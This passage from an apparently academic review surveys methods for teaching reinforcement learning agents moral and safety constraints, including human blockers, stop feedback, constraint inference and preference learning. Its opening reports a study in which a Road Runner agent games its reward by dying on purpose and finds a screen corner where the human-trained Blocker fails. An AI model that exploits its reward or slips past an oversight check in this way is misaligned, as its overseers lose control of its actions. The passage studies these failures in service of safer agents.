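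Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed there because the corner looked different from its training examples. They then spent 20 minutes correcting human labelling errors in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

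The study also offers some evidence that blocking works better than penalties, as Leike and colleagues argued a year later without an experiment. Saunders and colleagues trained other agents that received a penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause it. In Pong and Road Runner, the agents kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty was larger than anything they could earn in an episode. In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it continues to train. Even an agent that had mastered the game attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode. The rate reached zero only when the researchers switched off further learning and removed the randomness from the agent's choices. A large enough penalty should have worked in theory, so this is good evidence for blocking, at least for agents like those of 2017.

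The main obstacle is the amount of human work. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120, or roughly 16,000 seconds (about four and a half hours). It took so little time only because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. With a better-behaved agent that attempted one in every 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, they estimate at least a year.

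Robotics researchers have since tried to reduce this work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives the person's job to a second learning agent, which decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person remains as a backup.

### Asking before acting

Another way to save work is for the agent to ask a person less often as its surroundings become familiar. *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes an agent that asks for guidance with probability p^f, where f is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings. With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, half the time after one answer and a quarter of the time after two. With p = 0.99, it still asks about 60% of the time after 50 answers. The person, called the "parent", sees two possible actions and picks one, accepts either or rejects both.

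The agent also records clips of its behaviour, and the parent later says which of two clips they prefer. Training adjusts the policy directly to match these preferences, so the agent does not need to try a dangerous action to learn its reward.

Frye and Feige tested this in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. They trained the agent from scratch 1,000 times with each method and counted how many times it died before it found the best policy.

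| Method | Average deaths | Questions before acting | Questions about clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Clips only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The agent used almost the same number of answers in the second and last rows, but asking beforehand reduced deaths from 47 to 0.6. The timing of its questions seems to have mattered more than their number.

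However, the parent in these tests was a program that never made a mistake. Saunders and colleagues' experience with wrong labels suggests that more deaths would occur with human parents.

Frye and Feige also tested what an agent does when its supervisor leaves. They trained the agent in a grid where taking a short cut brought a penalty only when a supervisor was present. The agent received no feedback on actions that nobody saw, so it could not learn to treat the supervisor's absence as permission. After 50 questions, they removed the supervisor and ran 100 trials. The agent never took the short cut, but it ran into a wall in four trials because the grid without the supervisor looked different from the one it had trained in.

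### Pressing stop

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a supervisor who can only stop the agent and send it back to the start. A careful supervisor presses stop before any harm occurs, so a stop does not mean that the agent's current position is bad. Their model gives the probability of a stop in state s under policy π as

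P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …])

Here cₜ is the danger of the step that comes t moves from now. The discount factor γ describes how far ahead the supervisor looks, and may differ from the one in the agent's task. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), a poster on the same work, calls α the supervisor's "worriedness".

Suppose that driving onto the lawn has a danger of 2, the other steps have none, and α = 1 and γ = 0.8, as in the paper's simulations. The supervisor presses stop with probability 0.86 as the robot drives onto the lawn, 0.64 when it is three steps away and 0.19 when it is ten steps away. The learner uses Bayesian estimation to find the dangers that best explain the stops it has received. It then subtracts the estimated danger from the reward, so the learned code acts as a penalty.

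Poletti and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated control tasks, with an agent that had to reach a goal among five hazards. A simulated supervisor gave it 10 pieces of feedback in each of 100 interactions. The agent broke fewer constraints than agents without feedback, although the researchers show the violations only in a graph. It also collected about five times as much reward as the best of those agents. The environment reset whenever the agent hit a hazard, which probably explains much of the higher reward. Avoiding hazards therefore helped the agent with its task, whereas the delivery robot loses 6 points by avoiding the garden.

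The team also asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent that had not been trained for safety and to say whether and when they would stop it. For four of the videos, the team compared the volunteers' typical stopping times with the model's, and the model came close in three. This was a fairly lenient test, because the researchers tried several values of γ and counted a match if any of them came close. The volunteers' answers were not used to train the agent.

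The method records every step without a stop as safe. Its simulated supervisor was always watching, but a real one who looked away would create the same false approvals as the night crossings. Even accurate stops provide limited information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an emergency stop compares a run only with an earlier part of itself. It therefore leaves more possible explanations open than comparisons between different runs do.

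### Separating unacceptable from ineffective

A person who shouts at the delivery robot may mean that it is rude or that it is slow. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, tried to prevent this confusion with a system called STAR. A human teammate uses separate buttons to tell the agent whether an action was effective and whether it was permissible. The agent learns a model of each judgement, ranks its actions by predicted effectiveness and takes the highest-ranked one that passes its "social filter".

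Their test used a version of Tetris in which two agents took turns and shared the goal of clearing rows. Each agent liked some pairs of neighbouring colours and disliked others. A move was unacceptable under one code if it reduced the team's total satisfaction with the board, and under a stricter code if it harmed any other agent. The researchers compared four kinds of feedback over the same ten games.

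Agents that learned only from feedback on effectiveness cleared the most rows but made many unacceptable moves. Those that learned only from feedback on permissibility made the fewest unacceptable moves but also cleared the fewest rows. Agents that received both kinds of feedback through separate channels improved on both measures, and in the last three games they cleared almost as many rows as the code allowed. When the researchers merged the channels into one, the agents behaved much like those that had learned only from feedback on effectiveness.

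The delivery routes show why merging the channels fails. The garden route is effective but unacceptable, and the bypass is slow but acceptable, so each earns one positive and one negative signal. After merging, the robot cannot tell the two routes apart.

Alkoby and colleagues present their results as graphs and give no totals for labels or violations. The feedback came from a "human proxy", a program that applied a policy a person had taught it, so it was more consistent than live teammates would be. STAR assumes that the team agrees about its norms and that every state has a permissible action. A robot behind the locked gate would break the second assumption, since its filter would reject every move. STAR's designers also excluded actions that could cause real harm because they think those should be forbidden outright.

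Recent methods for language models and other agents also separate the two judgements. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people compare two runs and say which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds yes-or-no judgements of harmlessness without a comparison. It also requires every policy the agent tries during training to stay within the harmlessness limits. Safety during training requires a lot of feedback, though. The leading term in the paper's bound on the number of human answers is proportional to 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies that term by 256.

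*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls such separate labels unrealistic and learns from crowd preferences that mix several unknown aims. STAR's merged channel suggests this will be difficult, although STAR's agents treated the mixture as a single score and did not try to separate it.

### Which step to blame

An objection to a whole run doesn't identify the step that caused it. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a person can prevent at the last moment. They note that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier.

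Frye and Feige determine which action to blame by controlling what the parent compares. Both clips start from the same state but have different first actions, and the agent chooses the remaining actions with policies it has already trained on shorter clips. Training then attributes the parent's preference to the first action alone. Gradually lengthening the clips lets the agent learn about consequences several steps away. In a garden-watering grid, the agent moved from clips of one action to clips of four, with 1,000 questions at each length. It ended up watering far more plants than the parent's own strategy, which watered about two per episode.

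*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses simpler labels. An evaluator divides a run into segments and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The learning program gives every step the label of its segment, then classifies a step as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

Suppose people judge 20 complete deliveries. They reject the 12 in which the robot crosses the garden and accept the 8 in which it uses the street. Driving onto the lawn appears only in rejected runs, so the program correctly forbids it. But the program also forbids handing over the parcel, because that appears in 12 rejected runs and only 8 accepted ones. It would have allowed the handover if the numbers had been equal. Shorter segments help because people can reject the lawn and accept the handover separately. Chirra and colleagues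 prove that such errors are certain to disappear only if people judge every step.

In this proof, all the errors are false positives, because every segment with an unsafe step gets an unsafe label. This assumes enough data and an evaluator who misses nothing. The resulting code is cautious, but in the example it would stop the robot from delivering anything.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) instead looks for the steps that best explain why people rejected a run. A neural network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. For the garden route, the factors might be 0.99, 0.98, 0.05 and 0.99. Their product is about 0.05, and the third step accounts for almost all of the drop. If the handover also appears in accepted runs, the network has to keep the handover's factor close to 1 to predict those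 runs correctly, so it avoids the false positive above.

The agent then maximises reward while keeping the average predicted acceptability above a chosen level, usually 0.9, which lets it fail in up to one run in ten. TraCeS assumes that later actions cannot undo a violation. Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks, with labels calculated from costs the agent couldn't see. It learned policies that met the constraints and needed much less feedback than a comparison method with equally little information. They also ran a small study with human feedback.

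Even perfect labels may not determine which step made a run unacceptable. If the robot drives onto the lawn every time it goes through the gate, the two steps always appear together in rejected runs, and the network can assign the low factor to either. Either assignment keeps the robot off the lawn. But if someone later built a public path behind the gate, a robot that had learned to avoid the gate would never use the path.

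### Extending a ban to new situations

To apply a complaint about one garden to other places, Poletti and colleagues describe each state and action with a list of features and estimate a danger for each feature. The danger of an action is then a weighted sum:

c(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

If φ₁ is 1 on private land and φ₂ is 1 on grass, the garden has both features, and an objection there could raise either weight. A robot that raised both would also avoid the grass in a public park. If people then watched it cross the park without complaint, the weight on grass would fall, and most of the garden's danger would come from the weight on private land. The robot would then avoid a paved private yard that it had never seen. Feedback that gave the reason for the objection could immediately identify which feature people objected to.

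A neural network finds its own features, which is convenient but makes the network harder to check. The Blocker for Pong worked perfectly with new agents, including one trained to seek out the catastrophe zone, but these agents all played the same game with the same simple rule. In Road Runner, the Blocker failed in an unfamiliar corner of the screen.

To test new layouts, Frye and Feige generated 50 small grids in which the agent had to move a box to reach its goal without making a push it could not undo. An agent that had practised on 20 or 40 of the grids needed fewer answers to learn ten new ones than an agent without practice. The new grids contained the same kinds of objects as the old ones, so the result is only weak evidence of how a robot would handle something entirely new.

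A cautious agent could ask for help whenever its surroundings are unfamiliar, as the parented agent does. Chirra and colleagues similarly show people only runs with enough new states, so the number of questions falls as training continues. This approach is difficult because the program must detect when something is new. Saunders and colleagues point out that a program that decides when to call a person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is almost as hard as recognising the catastrophe itself.

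### Scores that do not come from people

Some researchers would rather not rely on people's reactions. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, object to programmers choosing moral rewards by intuition and propose taking the numbers from mathematical models that experts already use. They call this "cutting out the error-prone middle human", although people still choose the ethical principles.

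They tested the idea with a drone in three settings. For disaster relief, the value of flying over an area came from a formula that predicts deaths, people affected and financial damage from population, area and GDP. In a game reserve, it came from a standard ecological model of predators and prey, which estimated how much the drone would disturb the animals. For delivering a defibrillator, it came from a formula for the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest, 0.549 × t^(−0.584), where t is the delay in minutes. This gives a 55% chance after one minute and 21% after five.

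Rigley and colleagues ran 90 experiments on grids of 20 by 20 squares. They used five grids per setting, and on each grid they compared one model-based reward with five rewards that a single programmer had tuned by hand. The drone with the model-based reward disturbed no wildlife in any grid, while drones with hand-tuned rewards often did. In the disaster setting, the model-based drone relieved more total damage than the hand-tuned average in four of the five grids, although some individual hand-tuned drones beat it. In the medical setting, it only matched the best hand-tuned drones.

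The comparison favours the models, because the researchers largely judged the results by the same quantities that the model-based drone had learned to optimise. The programmers also still made some moral choices themselves. They calculated the disaster score by multiplying deaths, people affected and financial damage, assuming that all three were equally important.

This approach seems most useful where people agree on what counts as harm and experts can measure it. The drone can use a model of cardiac arrest to estimate how much a minute's delay matters, which most bystanders could not tell it. But no such model would show that the garden's owner minds a robot on the lawn, so the delivery robot would still have to learn that from the owner.

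## Inferring the code from behaviour and comparisons

The robot can learn about the garden even if the owner says nothing. If couriers keep walking ten steps along the street when four steps across the lawn would reach the same house, something is probably keeping them off the lawn. Researchers call this constraint inference. The learner starts with a description of the task and its rewards, observes people doing the task, and searches for the bans that best explain why they gave up some of the return.

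### What a longer route reveals

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation. They used the maximum-entropy model of behaviour, in which people tend to choose runs with high returns but sometimes settle for less. The probability of a run with task return G is

P(run) = exp(k × G) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(k × G) over every run the code permits, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. k measures how strongly people favour runs with a higher return. At k = 0 they pick among the permitted runs at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the one with the highest return.

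A ban removes runs from Z, so each remaining run becomes more likely. For the three delivery routes, with returns of 16, 10 and 4, the chance that a courier takes the street is as follows.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing is forbidden | 0.00247 | 0.30 |
| The garden is forbidden | 0.9975 | 0.65 |
| Second row divided by the first | 403 | 2.2 |

The last row is the factor by which seeing one courier on the street raises the odds that the garden is forbidden. It equals the ratio of the two normalising sums, (e^16k + e^10k + e^4k) / (e^10k + e^4k), because the courier's own return appears in both probabilities and cancels. If a robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the garden is forbidden and has no doubts about the bypass, one courier raises that probability to 0.99 if the robot assumes k = 1, but only to 0.35 if it assumes k = 0.1. About eight couriers at k = 0.1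 provide as much evidence as one at k = 1.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how rational the robot assumes people are. If the courier took the street only to post a letter, a robot that assumed k = 1 would be almost certain of a ban that doesn't exist. The robot can estimate k by watching the same people in a situation where it already knows the restrictions. Scobee and Sastry do something like this in one of their tests, where they first learn a reward from people walking across an empty floor. The scale of that reward has the same effect as k.

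The model also cannot infer a ban that even one person in the data breaks. If the garden is forbidden, the model gives any run through it a probability of zero, so a single courier who cuts across the garden rules out the ban, however many others go round. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this weakness and suggest that later work should allow for constraints that people occasionally break. Until then, someone has to remove the violations from the data before learning begins, which requires already knowing at least part of the code.

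### Adding one ban at a time

Comparing every possible code is easy with three routes, but the number of codes doubles with each candidate ban. For larger tasks, Scobee and Sastry therefore use a greedy method that adds one ban at a time.

1. Start with an empty code and calculate how often each run would occur.
2. List the candidate bans, each of which covers a single state, action or feature. Discard any that a demonstration violates.
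3. Add the candidate that removes the largest share of the expected runs. This is the ban that makes the demonstrations most likely, because it reduces Z the most.
4. Recalculate and repeat. Stop when another ban would hardly improve the match between the expected runs and the observed ones.

After two rounds, the bans are guaranteed to cover at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would cover. The guarantee weakens with each further ban, but never falls below about 63%.

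The stopping rule matters as much as the choice of ban. Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch between expected and observed runs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly. In their examples, they stop adding bans when another would reduce the divergence by 0.1 or less. If every courier takes the street, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the street's probability.

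| Code | Mismatch at k = 1 | Mismatch at k = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 6.00 | 1.22 |
| Garden forbidden | 0.002 | 0.44 |
| Garden and bypass forbidden | 0 | 0 |

At k = 1 the method forbids only the garden. At k = 0.1 it also forbids the bypass, since that reduces the mismatch by another 0.44. Setting k this low assumes that people choose almost at random, so about a third of them should take the bypass. When nobody does, the method infers a ban. Assuming too little rationality therefore also creates false positives, because the method treats people's dislike of slow routes as a moral objection.

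Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid, where an agent travelled from one bottom corner to the other and tried to keep the distance short. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found constraints on a feature, an action and individual squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move anyway. False bans became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with a lower stopping threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the code could match the data closely and still contain many false bans, so a good fit is weak evidence that a code is correct.

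They also used other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and divided the floor into squares a foot wide. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also added three bans where there was no obstacle. This is one of the few tests of constraint inference on real human behaviour, although the volunteers were avoiding a physical obstacle and made no moral judgement.

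*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on the greedy method to extend constraint inference to continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle. Later work extended it to environments that involve chance.

### What behaviour leaves open

Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the most likely code forbids everything absent from the demonstrations, because each extra ban makes Z smaller and the demonstrations more likely. A robot that had watched ten couriers would forbid every step that none of them took.

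A different problem is that habit or ignorance can look like a moral constraint. A courier who always takes the street to greet a friend leaves the same record as one who believes the garden is off limits. So does a courier who has never noticed the gap in the hedge. More recordings of the same delivery do not help distinguish these explanations, since all three predict the same route.

These mistakes may not matter as long as the task stays the same. The robot loses nothing by wrongly treating the bypass as forbidden, because it would never go that way. But if the company opens a second depot on the bypass, the robot will refuse a harmless route. The agent in the grid test has the opposite problem. It failed to learn that one diagonal move is forbidden, and a new goal in the upper left corner would make that move attractive.

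A simple remedy is to limit what the learner may forbid. Scobee and Sastry mention drawing up a library of plausible constraints in advance, though this requires some of the work of writing rules by hand. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of their objective that subtracts a penalty for each ban, so the learner adds a ban only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. At k = 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 would leave the bypass open, because forbidding it improves the fit by only 0.44 per run, while forbidding the garden improves it by 0.78. But with ten couriers, forbidding the bypass would improve the fit by 4.4 in total, which exceeds the penalty. Unless the penalty grows with the amount of data, it eventually stops having any effect.

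Kim and colleagues (2023) use demonstrations from several tasks that share a code. Suppose the robot also watches people deliver to a garage on the bypass. Once one of them uses the bypass, the robot can rule out a ban on it. If other couriers going to the house next door take a footpath rather than cross the same garden, a preference for the street can no longer explain why they avoid the lawn. A moral code should restrict people whatever their errand, while a habit usually belongs to one person. But this method only helps with actions that at least one task makes attractive, and it requires the code to be the same for all the tasks.

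A learner may also be wrong about what the demonstrators wanted. David Lindner and colleagues (2023) study how to stay safe when the demonstrators' rewards are unknown. Suppose one acceptable courier spends an average of 2 minutes outside the nursery and makes noise for 6, while another spends 6 minutes there and makes noise for 2. If both respect a limit on some weighted sum of the two quantities, so does a courier who averages 4 minutes of each, because that courier's weighted sum is the average of theirs. The robot can therefore pursue its own reward as long as its averages lie between those of the demonstrations, without knowing the limit or why the couriers behaved as they did. But it must forgo anything outside that range, even if it is harmless.

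Bayesian methods keep a probability for every possible code instead of choosing one. Suppose the robot starts with a 0.2 probability that the garden is forbidden and, independently, a 0.2 probability that the bypass is. It then sees five couriers take the street.

| Assumed k | Probability that the garden is forbidden | Probability that the bypass is forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Almost 1 | 0.20 |
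| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

At k = 1 the probability for the bypass has not changed. The couriers would have avoided it anyway, so their behaviour contains no information about whether it is allowed. The unchanged probability is more useful than a code that lists the bypass as permitted or forbidden, because the robot can use it as a signal to ask somebody before taking the bypass for the first time. The second row shows that Bayesian estimates do not protect the robot from a wrong k. The robot now assigns a fairly high probability to a ban that does not exist, and more couriers on the street would raise that probability further.

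### Moral codes learned from demonstrations

Several researchers have applied these ideas to behaviour with a moral element. Their methods differ mainly in how the agent combines what it learns from demonstrations with its own task.

Wu and Lin thought it unrealistic to collect demonstrations for every task. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), they assume instead that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve. Their system compares the agent's policy with one estimated from general human data. If the agent is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, it receives a penalty. If it is less likely than people to take an action that they nearly always take, it receives a bonus for taking it. Both the penalty and the bonus grow with the distance between the two policies.

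One test used a grid of 10 by 10 squares where a robot fetched milk from the opposite corner. It earned 20 for the milk and lost 1 for each other step. There were 16 babies in the room, and the robot was supposed to comfort the five who were crying and avoid stepping on the others. The task reward did not depend on the babies, and 48,620 routes reached the milk in the minimum of 18 steps. With the extra rewards, the robot learned to step on fewer babies and comforted more of them than the simulated humans did, because it could plan a route past several of them.

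In two driving tests, the agent had to avoid injured cats or pick up confused elderly people from the road. It hit fewer cats without losing significant reward or hitting more cars. It lost slightly more reward when rescuing people, since it had to change lanes to reach them.

Wu and Lin used no data from people. They generated random walks that obeyed ethical rules, which in the milk test meant avoiding quiet babies and comforting nearby crying ones with a probability of 0.95. In the cat test, the simulated drivers put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding other cars. Many real drivers would reject that order, but the method would learn it as readily as a better one. The method also treats rare behaviour as wrong, so it would penalise a robot for taking the bypass if hardly anyone else did. Data from people with many different goals should reduce this error, for the same reason that using several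 tasks helps with constraint inference.

In Pac-Man, eating ghosts earns points. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to avoid eating them, although philosophers have questioned whether sparing ghosts is a moral matter. The agent learned one policy from demonstrations that followed this restriction and another from the game's score, and a program chose which policy made each move. An observer can see which policy was in control at any moment, which makes the agent's behaviour easier to explain. The method is weaker than a ban because the agent can still eat a ghost whenever the program selects the score-maximising policy.

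*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar design but learns a penalty for each feature instead of a ban. The method raises a feature's penalty when its current model predicts more of that feature than the demonstrations contain, and lowers the penalty when the model predicts less. If the model predicted that couriers would cross lawns in half their runs, but they did so in only one run out of ten, the penalty on lawns would rise until the predicted rate fell to one in ten. An occasional violation therefore no longer rules out a restriction.

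The experiments used the same kind of 9 by 9 grid as Scobee and Sastry, but each action had a 10% chance of failing and moving the agent in a random direction. On the original problem, with strict bans and no randomness, the new method produced fewer false positives than Scobee and Sastry's when there were few demonstrations and did about as well when there were many. It also recovered penalties when actions could fail, and both kinds of error fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew.

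Glazier and colleagues then compared two ways of combining the task policy with the policy that respects the penalties. The first was a weighted average of the two policies' probabilities. The second was multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of human choice in which a decision-maker considers one criterion at a time, switches between criteria at random, and gradually builds up a preference for each option.

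They use the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middle option, to show why the average may not be enough. Suppose the task policy gives the garden, street and bypass probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the other policy favours routes far from houses and gives them 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Many people would choose the street. But every weighted average gives the street 1/3 and leaves 2/3 for the other two routes, so at least one of them is always at least as likely as the street. The psychological model can make the street the most likely choice.

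In 100 random grids, agents that used the psychological model reached the goal in fewer steps and violated fewer constraints than those that used the average. But the demonstrations came from an optimal agent that knew the constraints, and Glazier and colleagues left tests with human decision-makers for later. Their results therefore don't show whether the method makes the trade-offs people would make.

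In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) extract the norms from demonstrations before the agent starts to learn its task. If every demonstrator who reached a state took the same action there, that action is obligatory. If they took different actions, all of those are permitted. Everything else is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry tried to avoid this extreme solution, but Scheutz and Little adopt it to keep the agent from violating any norm while it learns.

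The approach was tested in a simulated supermarket whose norms included not shoplifting, not bumping into people and not standing too close to them. For the subtask of fetching a basket, the learner was given 1,000 demonstrations and found a single obligatory action in 278 (80%) of the 349 squares where it had to make a decision. The agent could fetch the basket almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary learner needed around 1,500 attempts to become reliable. In the full shopping task, the ordinary learner sometimes violated norms more than 50 times in one episode early in training.

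The demonstrator was another agent, trained with a 50-point penalty for each violation. Most of the "obligations" in the aisles were probably just the shortest way to the baskets, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the learner may confuse the best action with a required one. The promise of no violations also assumes that every move succeeds. If a shopper bumped the robot into a square that no demonstrator had visited, every action there would be forbidden and the robot would have no permitted way back. If the delivery robot learned from one courier on the street, it would treat all ten steps as duties.

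A second algorithm looks for more general norms by comparing runs with different shopping lists. It finds the places that both runs visit and checks what changed between them. It inferred from two runs that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These norms would make sense in another supermarket, unlike an instruction to walk north from a particular square. They still depend on which runs the algorithm compares. If both shoppers had happened to buy milk, it could have made that an obligation too.

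### Learning from comparisons

A person can compare two runs without having to perform either, so comparisons can cover routes that nobody would choose to demonstrate. The usual model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives the probability that someone prefers run A to run B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

where u is the value the person places on a run. Suppose that u is the task return minus an unknown penalty p for crossing the garden. The street is then as good as the garden at p = 6, so somebody who prefers the street probably attaches a penalty of more than 6 to the crossing. If they would rather see the robot take even the bypass, the penalty is probably above 12. Demonstrations could not reveal the second figure, because a courier who avoids the garden can always take the street.

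*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* describes how Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) use Bayesian inference to learn constraints from people's preferences between demonstrations, instead of from the demonstrations alone. However, comparisons show only that the penalty for an objectionable act is larger than the difference in return between the routes compared, so they cannot distinguish an absolute ban from a very large penalty.

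*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses demonstrations to learn what several experts value and comparisons to determine how much weight each should get. The system first learns a separate reward function from each expert's runs. It then trains an agent on a weighted sum of these functions and the task reward, and periodically has a person compare two of the agent's runs. After each answer, it updates the probabilities of the possible weights. To keep the number of questions low, it selects pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining possibilities.

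In the first test, six lost people stood on a 6-by-6 grid, and the agent earned points for time spent at a fire extinguisher. It learned from 50 demonstrations the value of rescuing people, and then had to put rescues first and time at the extinguisher second. The comparison method learned a single reward from preferences alone.

| | MORAL | Preferences alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 25 | 1,000 |
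| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Steps spent on the fire, out of 75 | 40.1 | 12.3 |

The test slightly favoured MORAL because it also had the demonstrations and the task reward. The result still suggests that each comparison is more useful when the agent has already learned the goals and only needs to learn how to balance them.

A larger test, on a 16 by 16 grid, had packages to deliver, people to help, dirty tiles to clean and vases to avoid. One expert helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues then left out the delivery reward and gave the system deliberately bad answers, always favouring the run with more broken vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training. Because both experts had avoided breaking vases, no positive weighting of their rewards could make it attractive.

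This protection works only if every reward in the mixture includes the norm. When Peschl and colleagues included the delivery reward, which ignored vases, agents that gave more weight to deliveries broke more vases. The learned norm acted as a penalty that a large enough weight on deliveries could outweigh. A program produced all the demonstrations and answers in these tests. When it answered randomly 10% of the time, the agent's behaviour moved noticeably further from the intended balance, so real people would probably need to answer more questions.

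*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* similarly relies on agreement. It assumes that each person's reward has a personal part and a shared part, and that the shared part subtracts a large amount K for anything unsafe. Suppose a delivery takes at most 16 steps and the personal part adds or subtracts at most 1 point per step. The personal parts of two runs can then differ by at most 32 points, so if K is greater than 32, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. The paper proves that a single reward function learned from enough of these comparisons will also rank safe runs above unsafe ones.

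Adding that reward function to a new task is still risky, because it includes the crowd's tastes as well as its shared concerns. The paper proves that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned ranking matches that group's ranking exactly. If most of the answers came from people who liked slow robots, a robot would travel slowly along the street even when carrying an urgent parcel.

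The proposed solution learns behaviours instead of an additional reward. A neural network finds groups of similar preferences in the data and learns a policy for each. The method then fixes these policies and trains a second policy to maximise the new task's reward by switching between them. Since every group objects to unsafe actions, none of the available behaviours should include them. The paper reports averages over six simulated control environments, scaled so that an agent with access to the true safety reward has a return of 1 and an agent that ignores safety has a cost of 1.

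| Method | Task return | Safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Crowd reward added to task reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Switching between learned behaviours, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| True safety reward available | 1.00 | 0.01 |

One version of the switching method did worse than average in an environment where the agent had to reach a target, still incurring 17% of the cost of ignoring safety. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the switching method's averages changed by less than 0.02, while the performance of adding the rewards worsened by at least 0.1.

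Most of the argument depends on the simulated crowd's perfect agreement about safety. Randomly reversing some of the answers made the agents less safe, though it hardly affected their task return. Real neighbours might disagree about whether a robot on the lawn matters, and then the method would have no shared objection to find. A crowd can also share a dislike that has nothing to do with morality. If everyone found the bypass ugly, the agent might avoid it as consistently as it avoids the garden.

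Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people broadly agree on what a value such as sustainability means in a given setting, but differ in how much they care about it. To separate the shared meanings from the individual priorities, their system first learns a reward function for each value from comparisons that concern only that value. It then learns each person's weights on the values from the runs that person chooses.

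They illustrate this with two car journeys, scored for efficiency and sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 and −2.0, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency, the totals are 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient, because it is much more sustainable. A learner that assumed people always put their most important value first would misinterpret this choice.

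The same arithmetic prevents the model from expressing a ban. If privacy were one of the values, a large enough saving in time would always justify a trip across the garden. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their approach as consequentialist. They also assume that a run's score on each value is the sum of its steps' scores. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that moral reasons can always be added in this way.

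A person's choices may also fit many different weights. The driver's decision to take the motorway shows only that efficiency matters to them less than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability, which is also true of somebody who doesn't care about efficiency at all. If the city route had scored −1.0 on sustainability, it would have been better on both values, and a choice between the two routes would have revealed nothing about the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues encounter this difficulty in one of their two simulated settings, a road network modelled on Shanghai's, because the values there are correlated. To learn how much somebody cares about each value, the learner needs to see them choose between routes that are each better on a different value.

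## How different codes trade immoral actions against task performance

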